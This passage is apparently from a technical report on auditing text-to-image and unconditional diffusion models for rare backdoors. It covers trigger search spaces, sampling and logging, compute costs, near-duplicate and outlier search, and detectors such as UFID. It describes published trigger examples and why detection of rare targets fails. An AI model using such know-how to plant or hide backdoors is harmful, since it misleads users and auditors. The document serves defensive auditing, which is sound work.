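Instead of using realistic prompts, an auditor could also try every trigger of a given form. The number of triggers depends on the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP, which is also among the two or three text encoders in SDXL, SD3.5 and FLUX, according to *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026). CLIP splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Its default vocabulary size is 49,408, according to Hugging Face's documentation for its CLIP software.

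| Form of trigger | Published examples | Prompts needed to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | "kitty" (VillanDiffusion); an invisible zero-width space (BadT2I, another attack on text-to-image models) | 49,408 |
| One unusual character | A zero from the Odia script that looks like an "o" (Struppek and colleagues' attack) | More than 150,000 |
| Two tokens | "latte coffee" (VillanDiffusion); "beautiful cat" (EvilEdit) | 2.44 billion |
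| Five tokens | "I like this photo." (BadT2I) | About 3 × 10²³ |

The second row is included because CLIP splits some rare characters into several tokens, so a scan of single tokens would miss them. Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, has more than 150,000, which is still few enough to scan.

There are $49{,}408^2$ = 2,441,150,464 possible token pairs, too many to search completely. A partial search may still be worthwhile because some attackers choose ordinary language. Pairing 1,000 common adjectives with 1,000 common nouns gives a million prompts, which would probably include "beautiful cat" but not "latte coffee".

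Even the scan of single tokens can miss triggers that act only on a particular object, such as one that makes the model draw a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. To find these, the auditor would have to pair each token with each object that might be affected. With 100 everyday objects, that takes 4.9 million prompts, or fewer if each prompt mentions several objects.

A trigger may also fail on the first try. In Lin and colleagues' tests, BadT2I's patch appeared in 99.6% of triggered images, so one image would almost always reveal it. EvilEdit succeeded 61.1% of the time, so a 95% chance of seeing its effect requires four images per prompt. When judged by an image classifier, their second measure, EvilEdit succeeded only 37.1% of the time, which raises the requirement to seven. The advice to generate one image per prompt applies when the auditor has unlimited prompts. In a complete scan,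 the trigger may appear in only one prompt, so each prompt needs several images. Four images for each token come to about 198,000.

Packing many tokens into each prompt could shorten the search. CLIP accepts 77 tokens at a time, two of which mark the beginning and end, so 659 prompts of 75 tokens each would cover the whole vocabulary. About 33 million would cover every pair of neighbouring tokens. But attackers usually train with normal captions, so a trigger may not work in the middle of a jumble. If it did work, a fixed target image would stand out among the results, but a replaced object would be almost impossible to notice because there would be no sensible picture to compare it with.

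Newer models may need a different count. FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model from October 2026, processes prompts with the language model Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct (EconoTimes, 2026, *FLUX 3 Image Klein Distilled Model Edits a 2,048-by-2,048 Image*), so CLIP's 49,408 tokens aren't relevant to it.

### Samplers, files and records

Since some backdoors, such as BadDiffusion, depend on the sampler, an auditor can split the images evenly between a random and a deterministic one. If the backdoor fires with only one of them, the split halves the overall firing rate and doubles the number of images needed. That increase is modest, given that an audit with only the wrong sampler might never produce a hit. An auditor who already knows which sampler and guidance weight the model will run with should generate most of the images with those settings.

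The auditor should also test the exact file that will be used. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes as a base model, a faster "distilled" model that needs fewer steps, and several lower-precision builds. A clean result for one may not hold for another. File names don't help tell models apart. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* points out that Diffusers, a widely used software library, saves components under a default name that many unrelated models share. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, identifies the file reliably.

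For each image, the log should contain the seed, the prompt or label, the sampler, the number of steps and the guidance weight. Without these, the auditor can't regenerate a suspicious image and study it. The seed may not be enough to recover the initial noise, because different software can turn the same seed into different noise. Saving the noise itself avoids this problem and takes only about 12 kilobytes for a 32 × 32 colour image.

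Reusing seeds harms the audit more. If four computers each use DDIM to generate 750 images from the same model without prompts, and all start from seed 0, the auditor has 3,000 files but only 750 different images. The upper limit on the firing rate is then 0.4% instead of 0.1%. The identical copies would also look like the near-duplicates the auditor is searching for.

A report of "no hits" also needs context. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report results at or near zero. It concludes that a count can be interpreted only with the sampling rule, a definition of the behaviour and an error criterion, and that a bare "0%" may not mean zero events. One of its examples is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled per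 prompt. The card doesn't give the number of flagged responses, so readers can't calculate how often individual responses were flagged. An audit that generates several images per prompt should report both the number of flagged prompts and the number of flagged images.

### Time and money

Black Forest Labs' model announcement, *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), includes NVIDIA's timings for images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. With 16 steps, the distilled model takes 0.55 seconds per image on a GB300, a data-centre chip, and 8.9 seconds on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. Black Forest Labs also sells images of about this size, generated on its own servers, from $0.009 each. An auditor can't run a stranger's weights there, but the price gives an idea of what the computing costs.

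| Images | One GB300 | One RTX 4070 | At $0.009 per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 (one hit at 0.1%) | 27 minutes | 7.4 hours | $27 |
| 29,956 (one hit at 0.01%) | 4.6 hours | 3.1 days | $270 |
| 49,408 (every CLIP token once) | 7.5 hours | 5.1 days | $445 |
| 299,572 (one hit at 0.001%) | 1.9 days | 31 days | $2,700 |
| 2.44 billion (every pair of CLIP tokens) | 43 years | 690 years | $22 million |

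A home computer can therefore run an audit for a firing rate of 0.1% overnight, and a small organisation can run one for even 0.001%. NVIDIA timed one image per run, so generating images in batches may be faster.

Other models can be several times slower. The base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein uses 50 steps and takes 1.7 seconds per image on the GB300 and 43.8 seconds on the slowest machine in NVIDIA's comparison. On that slowest machine, 29,956 images would take 15 days. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that Qwen Image 2.1, with 7 billion parameters, makes an image in under 30 seconds on hardware like the RTX 3090, an older consumer card, so 2,995 images would take up to 25 hours. Small models are much faster. At the DDPM speed that Song and colleagues estimated for a 2020 graphics card, 29,956 CIFAR-sized images take 12 hours.

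## Searching the generated images for hidden targets

A person viewing one image a second can look through 10,000 images in under three hours and would probably notice a cat among faces, but couldn't remember the images well enough to notice that two of them match. Viewing 300,000 images would take about two working weeks, so larger audits need software to pick out a few dozen images worth looking at.

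No published study appears to have tested such a search on a backdoor that affects well under 1% of generated images. The closest evidence comes from research on memorised images, training images that a model reproduces almost exactly, usually without any attack.

### Near-duplicates

If the target is one fixed image, the auditor can look for copies. A program uses an image-recognition network to convert each generated image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images have embeddings that are close together, so the program measures the distance between every pair, keeps the pairs below a threshold and joins them into groups.

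An audit of 10,000 images contains about 50 million pairs. If the backdoor fires in 0.1% of the images, about ten show the target, and those ten form 45 matching pairs. CLIP's image encoder can turn each image into a list of 512 numbers, and a graphics card can compare all 50 million pairs of lists in under a second. With 300,000 images there are 45 billion pairs. Comparing them is still practical, but a complete table of similarities would fill about 360 gigabytes, so the program should work in batches and store only the close pairs.

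Some backdoors have several target pictures. If picture $k$ appears in a share $p_k$ of the images, two images both show it with probability $p_k^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{matching pairs}]=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_k p_k^2$$

For a single picture at 0.1%, the formula gives an average of 50 pairs in 10,000 images. This is slightly more than the 45 pairs that exactly 10 hits would make, because the number of hits varies and extra hits add more pairs than missing hits remove. If 32 pictures share the 0.1% equally, the expected number of pairs falls to 1.6, and with 512 pictures to 0.1.

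The same arithmetic explains the birthday paradox, in which 23 people have an even chance of a shared birthday because they form 253 pairs. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used it to measure the variety of images produced by GANs, an older type of image generator. If a generator can produce $N$ images equally often, a sample of about $\sqrt N$ is likely to contain a repeat. For each batch of generated images, they had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, then checked those by eye for duplicates. For two face generators, batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that each generator could produce no more than about 160,000 different faces.

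Arora and Zhang point out that their test fails if a generator produces one image with a probability of 10% and spreads the rest over a huge number of others. Twenty samples would then probably contain a duplicate, despite the enormous variety. An auditor would want to find that one overproduced image. Arora and Zhang found a natural example in a GAN trained on bedrooms. The five most similar pairs all contained the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 images checked by hand.

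Auditors should not use Arora and Zhang's formula for the chance of a repeat when the target is rare. For $M$ samples and a set of $N$ images with total probability $\rho$, the formula gives a chance of at least $1-\exp(-M^2\rho/2N)$. But $\rho$ should be squared, because both images in a pair have to come from the set. The error is small when $\rho$ is close to 1. If a million images have a total probability of 1%, however, the published formula gives at least a 39% chance of a repeat among 10,000 samples, while the true chance can be as low as 0.5%.

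### The largest search so far

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total. They searched each caption's images for cliques, groups in which every image is nearly identical to every other. They counted a clique of at least ten as a likely memorised image. Searching for cliques gave fewer false positives than searching for pairs.

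They also had to prevent many unrelated images from matching just because both had mostly grey backgrounds. They cut each 512 × 512 image into 16 tiles, measured the difference between corresponding tiles, and used the largest of the 16 differences as the distance, so two images matched only if every pair of tiles was similar.

The search found 94 images that matched a training picture within a fixed distance, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. When Nasr and colleagues ranked the candidates by how tight their cliques were, they could identify 50 memorised images with no false positives. The same method, applied to 1,000 captions, found 23 memorised images for Imagen, which Google had not released.

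This is good evidence that near-duplicate search works on a very large collection, but an auditor can't copy the settings. The threshold of ten copies in 500 images is a rate of 2%, and a backdoor that fired on 1% of the images from a prompt would reach it only about 3% of the time. A backdoor may also fire across many prompts, so the auditor should search the whole collection at once instead of one prompt at a time.

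A minimum group size of three suits an audit better. At a firing rate of 0.1%, 10,000 images contain at least three targets 99.7% of the time. Requiring a third image also removes many chance matches. If one unrelated pair in a million passes the threshold, there will be about 50 false pairs, roughly as many as true ones, but three unrelated images would almost never all match.

That last estimate assumes that accidental matches are independent, and plain pictures break this assumption. When Nasr and colleagues compared about a million generated CIFAR-10 images with the training set, a strict distance threshold returned almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes. Other measures, including CLIP distance, were not reliable either. They solved the problem by asking whether the nearest picture was unusually near:

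$$\ell(\hat x,x)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{\alpha\cdot\text{average distance from }\hat x\text{ to its }n\text{ nearest pictures}}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the generated image, $x$ is the training picture and $\ell_2$ is the ordinary pixel distance. They set $\alpha=0.5$ and $n=50$. The ratio is unusual for a memorised car, which is close to one training picture and far from the rest, but not for a blue sky, which is close to many. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of the data, and used this rule to find 1,280 memorised images, or 2.5% of the training set.

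An auditor without the training data can apply the ratio to the generated images alone, but the result depends on $n$, the number of nearest neighbours used. Suppose $n = 50$. If there are ten copies of the target, nine of each copy's neighbours are other copies and 41 are ordinary images, so the average distance falls by only about a fifth and the ratio still stands out. If there are 100 copies, all 50 neighbours are copies and the ratio looks normal. The auditor should therefore repeat the search with several values of $n$, some well above the expected number of copies.

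### Newer ways to extract memorised images

Later studies needed fewer images or less information. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, matched the earlier attack with several orders of magnitude fewer runs of the network. His method works because some captions produce a memorised picture after a single denoising step. This helps an auditor who has a list of suspicious captions, but a backdoor that fires by chance on ordinary noise has no such caption to test.

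Models without prompts are harder to steer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed SIDE, which generates images, sorts them into clusters and uses the clusters as artificial labels to steer the model towards one cluster at a time. SIDE extracted training images from models that many researchers had assumed to be safe. An auditor who finds a small, odd cluster could try the same steering to get more images like those in it, although SIDE was tested on memorised images, not backdoors.

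In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added noise to an image and denoised it, for up to 10,000 cycles. They needed no prompts or training data. The image changed from cycle to cycle until the process reached one that the model kept restoring. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, one run kept producing a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then switched to a room with a white couch. Moderate noise produced logos and web-page placeholders, and stronger noise produced product photographs and furnished rooms. Reverse image searches found close matches on the web.

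That run used 43 of the sampler's 50 steps in each cycle, so it took about as much computing as generating 8,600 ordinary images. It is an open question whether the method would reach a backdoor target. A model that has learned to restore the target only when a trigger is mixed into the noise might lose the target after reaching it, because the added noise contains no trigger. The method also doesn't measure the firing rate, because each image depends on the one before.

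Similar prompts can produce near-duplicates too. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes six prompts for a flooring brand that gave nearly identical images when the researchers used the same random seed. Twenty images from each prompt came out in the same order across prompts. Drawing fresh noise for every image at least avoids the matching order.

### Outliers and small clusters

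Near-duplicate search misses a target that appears only once, and it may miss a target class whose images differ from one another, such as TrojDiff's handwritten 8s. Outlier search instead looks for images that are far from all the others.

The usual scores start from a set of real images. Around each one, a program draws a sphere in the embedding space that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Density counts how many of these spheres contain a generated image, and a low count means that few real images resemble it. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Rarity Score*, use the radius of the smallest sphere that contains it:

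$$\text{Rarity}(g)=\min_{r:\,d(g,r)\le R_k(r)}R_k(r)$$

where $g$ is the generated image, $r$ is a real one, $d$ is distance and $R_k(r)$ is the radius around $r$. A large value means that even the best-fitting real image has few close neighbours. In a set of faces, high scores went to people with colourful make-up or fancy hats.

If an image lies outside every sphere, Han and colleagues treat it as a possible defect and give it no rarity score. A cat generated by a face model would very likely be in this group, so an auditor who sorted the images by rarity score would never see it. The unscored images need their own ranking, for example by distance to the nearest real image. Han and colleagues chose $k=3$ because it kept the unscored images below 30% of the total in their tests, but at that rate nearly 3,000 of 10,000 images could still go unscored.

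If the auditor has no real images and uses the generated ones as the reference, copies of a target can make one another look typical. With ten copies of a fixed target and $k=3$, each copy's third-nearest neighbour is another copy, so the sphere around it is tiny and the target scores as one of the most typical images in the set. Setting $k$ to 50 solves this for ten copies. A near-duplicate search would find the copies anyway, so it makes sense to run both.

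Clustering is well suited to finding hidden targets from a foreign class. Ten handwritten 8s among 10,000 generated images are only loosely similar, but they are much closer to one another than to any photograph. The algorithm has to allow very small clusters, because one that divides the images into ten groups would put the 8s in whichever group was nearest.

In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also treat clusters of similar images as a sign of a backdoor. They count two images as similar when their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and suspect a backdoor when the measured share of similar images reaches one half. But they generate those images with a trigger reconstructed from the model. With ordinary sampling, a backdoor with a firing rate of 0.1% would put only one image in a thousand in the cluster, so a threshold of one half would miss it.

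### Comparison with a trusted reference

An auditor can use a reference to see what the suspect model should produce. The reference might be the training data the uploader claims to have used or a similar model from a trusted source. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that uploaders who fine-tune a public model usually name it. An auditor can therefore often download the original model as well.

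The search is simple when the auditor has the training data. The auditor finds the nearest training image to each generated image, then inspects the generated images with the largest distances. This catches a cat generated by a face model, unless the attacker has left the cat in the supplied data. An auditor who doesn't trust the data should also search it for near-duplicates.

A reference model gives a second set of generated images. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, developed a method called FINC for finding kinds of image that one model produces more often than another. FINC converts each image into a vector $\phi(x)$ whose products approximate the similarity between images. It averages $\phi\phi^\top$ over each set and subtracts:

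$$\Lambda=C_{\text{suspect}}-\rho\,C_{\text{reference}}$$

The directions in which $\Lambda$ has positive eigenvalues correspond to kinds of image that the suspect model makes more than $\rho$ times as often as the reference. A program can then pull out the images that lie furthest in each direction for the auditor to look at. *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* (Zhang, 2024) introduced an earlier method, the KEN score, which works on the same principle but requires a lot of computation for large samples.

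FINC may still miss a rare target. When the kinds of image are well separated, an eigenvalue is roughly the excess share, so a target that appears in 0.1% of images contributes about 0.001. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues used at least 50,000 images per model and aimed for an approximation error below 1%, which could still hide a value that small. The number of features their guarantee requires grows with the inverse fourth power of the error, so reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many features. Legitimate differences are also a problem, since cartoons will dominate the comparison if someone has fine-tuned a model to draw them.

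For text-to-image models, newer methods also link the difference to the prompt. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (Dunlap, 2025) describes CompCon, which searches for visual features that are more common in one model and for the prompt concepts that go with them. It found, for example, that the model PixArt tends to draw wet streets when a prompt mentions loneliness. *PromptSplit* (2026) looks for the categories of prompt on which two models disagree. In a controlled test with a language model, researchers altered the answers to two of three groups of prompts, and the method identified both groups. These methods could expose a backdoor that changes the images for a whole category of prompts, but a backdoor that changes one image in a thousand would be much harder to find.

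A reference model can also help identify near-duplicates that are not backdoor targets. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that different models memorised almost the same images in the CIFAR-10 experiments above. If a trusted model trained on the same data repeats the same picture, the picture is probably a memorised image and not a target.

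### Why FID hardly reacts to a rare target

FID uses only the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set of images:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Suppose that a backdoored model matches a clean one, except that it replaces a share $p$ of the images with a fixed target. If the target's features are $\mu+d$, the new mean is $\mu+pd$, and the first term is

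$$\lVert(\mu+pd)-\mu\rVert^2=p^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

A target that is ten times rarer therefore has a hundred times less effect on this term.

The covariance term needs more care. The covariance becomes

$$\Sigma'=(1-p)\Sigma+p(1-p)\,dd^\top$$

which differs from $\Sigma$ in proportion to $p$, not $p^2$. If $d$ points along a principal direction in which the clean images have variance $\lambda$, the second term of FID works out as

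$$\left(\sqrt{(1-p)(\lambda+p\lVert d\rVert^2)}-\sqrt\lambda\right)^2+\left(1-\sqrt{1-p}\right)^2(\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma-\lambda)$$

When $p\lVert d\rVert^2$ is much smaller than $\lambda$, this term also shrinks with $p^2$. But if clean images hardly vary in the direction of the target, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the term is roughly $p\lVert d\rVert^2$. A target unlike anything in the clean images can therefore affect FID more than the mean term suggests.

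Even so, there is an upper limit. FID is never larger than the average squared distance the features would have to move to turn one set into the other. Only a share $p$ of the images has to change, so

$$\text{FID}\le p\left(\lVert d\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma\right)$$

The table below uses round numbers chosen for illustration, $\lVert d\rVert^2=225$ and $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma=175$.

| Firing rate $p$ | Mean term | Covariance term, $\lambda=1$ | Covariance term, $\lambda=0.01$ | Upper limit on FID |
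|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1.95 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

These figures compare the backdoored model with its own clean version, which the auditor doesn't have. Against real photographs, a clean model already has a mean error $m$, and the mean term becomes

$$\lVert m+pd\rVert^2=\lVert m\rVert^2+2p\,m\cdot d+p^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

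The middle part is proportional to $p$ and can be negative, so a backdoor can improve FID, as it did for most of the TEMPO-Diffusion models under DDPM. With $\lVert m\rVert=1$ and the same $d$, the middle part changes the score by at most 0.03 at a firing rate of 0.1%. An auditor who saw a small change in FID could not tell whether it came from a hidden target or from slightly different training.

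### Detectors for particular content

An auditor who knows which content would do the most harm can search for it directly. A company that generates advertisements might search for competitors' logos, and a children's publisher might search for nudity. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so a program can rank the images by how close they are to phrases such as "a company logo". For a known symbol, a classifier trained to recognize it is likely to be more accurate.

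Unlike near-duplicate search, a detector can find a target that appears only once, even if the rest of the image looks ordinary. But it finds only what is on the auditor's list, and an auditor who hadn't read about TEMPO-Diffusion would be unlikely to list a magenta square.

Rare targets also make false alarms a larger share of the flagged images. Suppose a detector finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 0.2% of clean images, the same false-alarm rate as Pan and colleagues' pattern classifier. In 10,000 images at a firing rate of 0.1%, it flags nine targets and about 20 clean images, which a person can check in a minute. In 300,000 images at 0.001%, it flags about three targets and 600 clean images. Some of the real logos it finds will also be unrelated to any backdoor, since logos and posters made up 14% of the memorised images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion.

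### Targets that look like ordinary images

Most of these searches fail if the backdoor makes a CIFAR-10 model generate horses. A varied set of horses contains no near-duplicates, and each horse has plenty of normal neighbours. An auditor can still count the horses, but in a model without labels, a backdoor that turns 0.1% of all images into horses raises their share only from the normal 10% to 10.09%.

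In 10,000 images, the number of horses varies by about 30 from chance alone, while the backdoor adds nine. To have a 95% chance of detecting the excess, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor would need about 1.2 million images. Detecting a visible fixed target at the same firing rate takes 2,995 images. The 1.2 million figure also assumes that the normal share of horses is exactly 10%, but a clean model's share could easily differ from that by more than the 0.09 percentage points the backdoor adds.

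If the model takes class labels, a classifier can find horses among the images requested as trucks, without an estimate of what share of the images would normally be horses. For text-to-image models, a program can compare the CLIP embeddings of each image and its prompt and list the worst matches. This could catch a cat where the prompt asked for a dog. It is less promising for styles, because a portrait in Picasso's style still matches a prompt for a portrait. If the auditor expects photographs, a detector for paintings would work better.

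### Small patches on different images

A patch causes the opposite difficulty, because only a small part of the image repeats. TEMPO-Diffusion's square covers one sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image. When two unrelated images both contain it, their pixel distance falls by only about 3%, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between images. Nasr and colleagues' tile rule works even less well here because it uses the tiles that differ most.

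The rule becomes useful if the auditor reverses it, cutting each image into 16 tiles and looking for pairs of images in which at least one tile matches. For 10,000 images, this takes a manageable 800 million comparisons of tiles in the same position. Overlapping tiles help if the patch crosses a tile boundary. If the patch appears in different positions, the program has to compare all 160,000 tiles with one another, or about 12.8 billion pairs.

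Plain tiles will cause many false matches, but discarding tiles with little detail would also remove the target, because the magenta square is completely plain. Jiang and colleagues use a similar filter on whole images when they reconstruct triggers, penalising images whose entropy (how varied the pixel values are) is very low or very high. The ratio of the nearest distance to the average works better here, because a sky-blue tile has hundreds of close neighbours, whereas a magenta one has nine and then nothing similar.

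The number of matching tiles also shows what kind of repetition the search has found. A fixed target matches in all 16 tiles, and a patch may match in only one. Webster uses the term "template verbatims" for an intermediate case, training pictures that a model reproduces largely intact but with some part changed. The furnished rooms that Sharma and Martiniani found are similar, because the furniture stayed the same while the pictures on the wall changed. A search that requires all 16 tiles to match would miss these rooms, but one that requires 12 would probably find them.

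## Separating real hits from false alarms

When targets are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly normal images. Suppose a backdoor fires on 0.05% of images. If the auditor generates 100,000 images, about 50 will show the target. A detector that catches 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of normal images will flag about 50 targets and 1,000 normal images. Fewer than 5% of the flagged images are real hits.

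### Adding a second test

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged image is real:

$$\frac{0.0005}{0.9995}\times\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx\frac{1}{20}$$

A second test with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 99 again, to about 4.9 to 1, or a probability of 83%. This holds only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when both examine the same image. For example, a program that compares pixels and one that compares embeddings can both wrongly flag an unusually plain image as a near-duplicate. If the second test wrongly flags 20% of the first test's false alarms instead of 1%, most of the benefit of adding it is lost.

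| Images that remain | Real targets | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 50 | 99,950 | 0.05% |
| After one test | 50 | 1,000 | 4.7% |
| After two independent tests | 49 | 10 | 83% |
| After two tests that share 20% of their errors | 49 | 200 | 20% |

A second test is more likely to be independent if it uses something other than the finished picture. *Backdoor Sentinel* checks whether the network's noise estimates are consistent from one denoising step to the next. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) tests a prompt by strengthening and weakening the model's attention to it and measuring how much the output of the cross-attention layers changes. But its results come from prompts to which the researchers had added the trigger, so they don't show how well the method would work on accidental hits.

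### From flagged images to flagged models

The same arithmetic applies to whole models. Nobody knows what share of the models on public sites have backdoors, but suppose it is one in 1,000. An audit that catches 99% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 110 out of 10,000 models, and only about ten of those would have a backdoor.

It is also hard to limit wrongful rejections to 1% of clean models. If the auditor generated 100,000 images from each model and rejected any model with even one flagged image, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one normal image in ten million. The detector above would flag about 1,000 images from each clean model, so the auditor would reject every clean model.

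Counting the flags doesn't reliably distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. A clean model would produce 1,000 flags on average and the backdoored one about 1,050, but the count varies by about 31 from chance alone. The auditor therefore has to examine the flagged images, first checking for innocent explanations.

### Innocent causes of strange or repeated images

Memorised training images are the hardest to tell apart from a backdoor's fixed target, because both appear as near-duplicates from different noise. The auditor can check whether a trusted model produces the same picture, and can also run a reverse image search for the original. In a text-to-image model, a caption that names a product and returns its advertisement suggests memorisation, whereas an unrelated phrase that returns the same picture suggests a backdoor. Finding the original online does not rule out a backdoor,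 because an attacker can choose a target that is already on the web.

Sampling failures usually look different from backdoor outputs. Jiang and colleagues found that some unplanted input patterns also make a model produce the same output, but these outputs are typically pure black or random noise. If a failed image becomes normal with more denoising steps or higher numerical precision, the cause was probably technical. Some Stable Diffusion software also has a safety filter that replaces blocked images with black ones, so the auditor should turn it off before sampling.

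Even a model without a backdoor can produce the same oddity across different prompts when the starting noise is reused. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that certain seeds, which set this noise, consistently produce greyscale images, large areas of sky or borders. When models filled in masked regions, some seeds tended to produce unwanted text. A classifier could identify with over 99.9% accuracy which seed had produced an image. A border that returns whenever the auditor reuses the same noise is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

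Rare but legitimate content comes from unusual examples in the training data. A face model may occasionally draw someone holding a cat because a few training photographs show people with cats. Such images usually differ from one another. If the training data is available, the auditor can search it for similar examples. An image showing only a cat would be more suspicious, though it could still come from a mislabelled photograph.

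Sometimes an auditor can't tell from the images whether a model was attacked or trained on bad data by accident. The attack by Pan and colleagues alters only the training data, so someone could produce much the same model by mistake if they trained it on garbage-truck photographs from a website that stamps its logo on every picture. The auditor could show that the model adds the logo, but could not show that anyone intended this.

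### Regenerating a suspicious image

To confirm a hit, the auditor should first regenerate it from the saved seed with the same software and settings. If this doesn't reproduce the image, the log may be wrong or a computing fault may have produced the original. For a pair of near-duplicates, the auditor should also compare the two noise arrays. In a model that generates 32 × 32 colour images, two independent arrays have a correlation of zero, give or take about 0.02. A correlation close to 1 means the program used the same noise twice.

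Reproducing a suspicious image doesn't show that it came from a backdoor, because memorised images can be reproduced too. A more informative test is to keep the initial noise but run DDPM with fresh noise in the later steps, perhaps 20 times. In a perfectly trained clean model, the finished image under DDPM is independent of the initial noise, so a memorised image should appear no more often than usual. If a pattern in the initial noise triggers the backdoor, the target image should appear much more often.

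An accidental hit contains only just enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor, so a rerun may not show the target again. Suppose a trigger adds 1 to every number in a 4 × 4 colour patch (48 numbers) and the poison rate is 10%. According to the formula for a perfectly trained network, the backdoor then fires on about 0.013% of clean noise arrays. If the auditor reruns an array that has fired once, using fresh later noise, the target returns about 46% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the full trigger is added. An auditor who expected every rerun to show the target could therefore wrongly dismiss a real hit.

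Some real backdoors would fail this test. Most of the TEMPO-Diffusion models hardly responded to triggered initial noise under DDPM, so their accidental hits may depend mainly on noise that the sampler adds later.

### Perturbing the input

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, developed a test based on the idea that a backdoor's output persists when the input changes slightly. UFID was designed to screen users' inputs, but an auditor can apply it to flagged images. For a model without prompts, it makes four altered copies of the initial noise $x$:

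$$x_j=x+0.01\,\epsilon_j,\qquad \epsilon_j\sim N(0,I)$$

Guan and colleagues' method generates an image from the original input and each copy, converts the images into CLIP embeddings and scores their overall similarity. A high score indicates a backdoor. To set the threshold, they generate images from 20 clean noise arrays, calculate each image's average similarity to the others and take the highest average. A clean input therefore passes only if its images differ about as much as images from unrelated noise.

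Such a small change in the noise is unlikely to make clean images differ that much. Guan and colleagues tested models without prompts using DDPM, and its fresh noise probably accounts for most of the variety. Under DDIM, a clean image would hardly change, and UFID would probably flag it. An auditor who uses DDIM needs a stronger perturbation, such as

$$x'=\sqrt{1-b^2}\,x+b\,\epsilon$$

which keeps the standard deviation of the noise at 1. The auditor can raise $b$ until ordinary images turn into different pictures, then see whether the suspicious one persists. Here too, an accidental hit may survive only some of the perturbations.

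Guan and colleagues measured UFID's performance by AUC, the probability that a triggered input scores higher than a clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Against TrojDiff and BadDiffusion, UFID averaged 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on faces, and it worked at poison rates from 5% to 30%. But these tests used equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs. On CIFAR-10, UFID caught 94% of the triggered inputs, and 93% of the inputs it flagged were triggered, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 7%. If it had the same error rates on accidental hits and examined all 100,000 images in the opening example, fewer than 1% of the flagged images would be real hits.

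UFID is more useful as a second test. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 40% of the images that both flagged would be real hits. Checking only the roughly 1,050 images that the first detector flagged would take about 5,250 new images, while checking every image would take 500,000. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used UFID with settings that take more computation, with 15 variations per input and a threshold calculated from 3,000 clean prompts.

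### Prompts and varied targets

For text-to-image models, UFID adds an unrelated phrase, such as "Iron Man", to the prompt instead of changing the noise. A normal model should generate a different image for each phrase, while a backdoored one should keep producing the target. UFID's average AUC fell to 0.89 on these models. AUC also depended on the image encoder. Against a VillanDiffusion backdoor with a fixed target, it was 0.94 with the default CLIP encoder but 0.64 with one trained on ImageNet photos.

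Varied targets are a more basic problem because they remove the similarity that UFID relies on. One BadT2I backdoor makes the model draw bicycles when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for a motorbike. The bicycles are as varied as normal images, and Guan and colleagues found that the scores for clean and triggered prompts were hard to tell apart. They then added a second score for how poorly each image matched its prompt, which brought AUC to 0.94 for replaced objects, 0.90 for patches and 0.86 for styles in tests with 100 prompts of each type.

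Later tests of UFID without the extra score gave much worse results. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, its AUC was 0.999 on a fixed-image attack but only 0.137 to 0.490 on four others. An AUC below 0.5 means that clean prompts tended to produce more similar images than backdoored ones, the opposite of what UFID assumes. On one of the four, Struppek and colleagues' text-encoder attack, UFID scored 0.374, whereas Guan and colleagues had reported 0.87 to 0.91. Guan and colleagues used models fine-tuned on faces or Pokémon pictures, while the later study used general photo captions, which may explain part of the difference.

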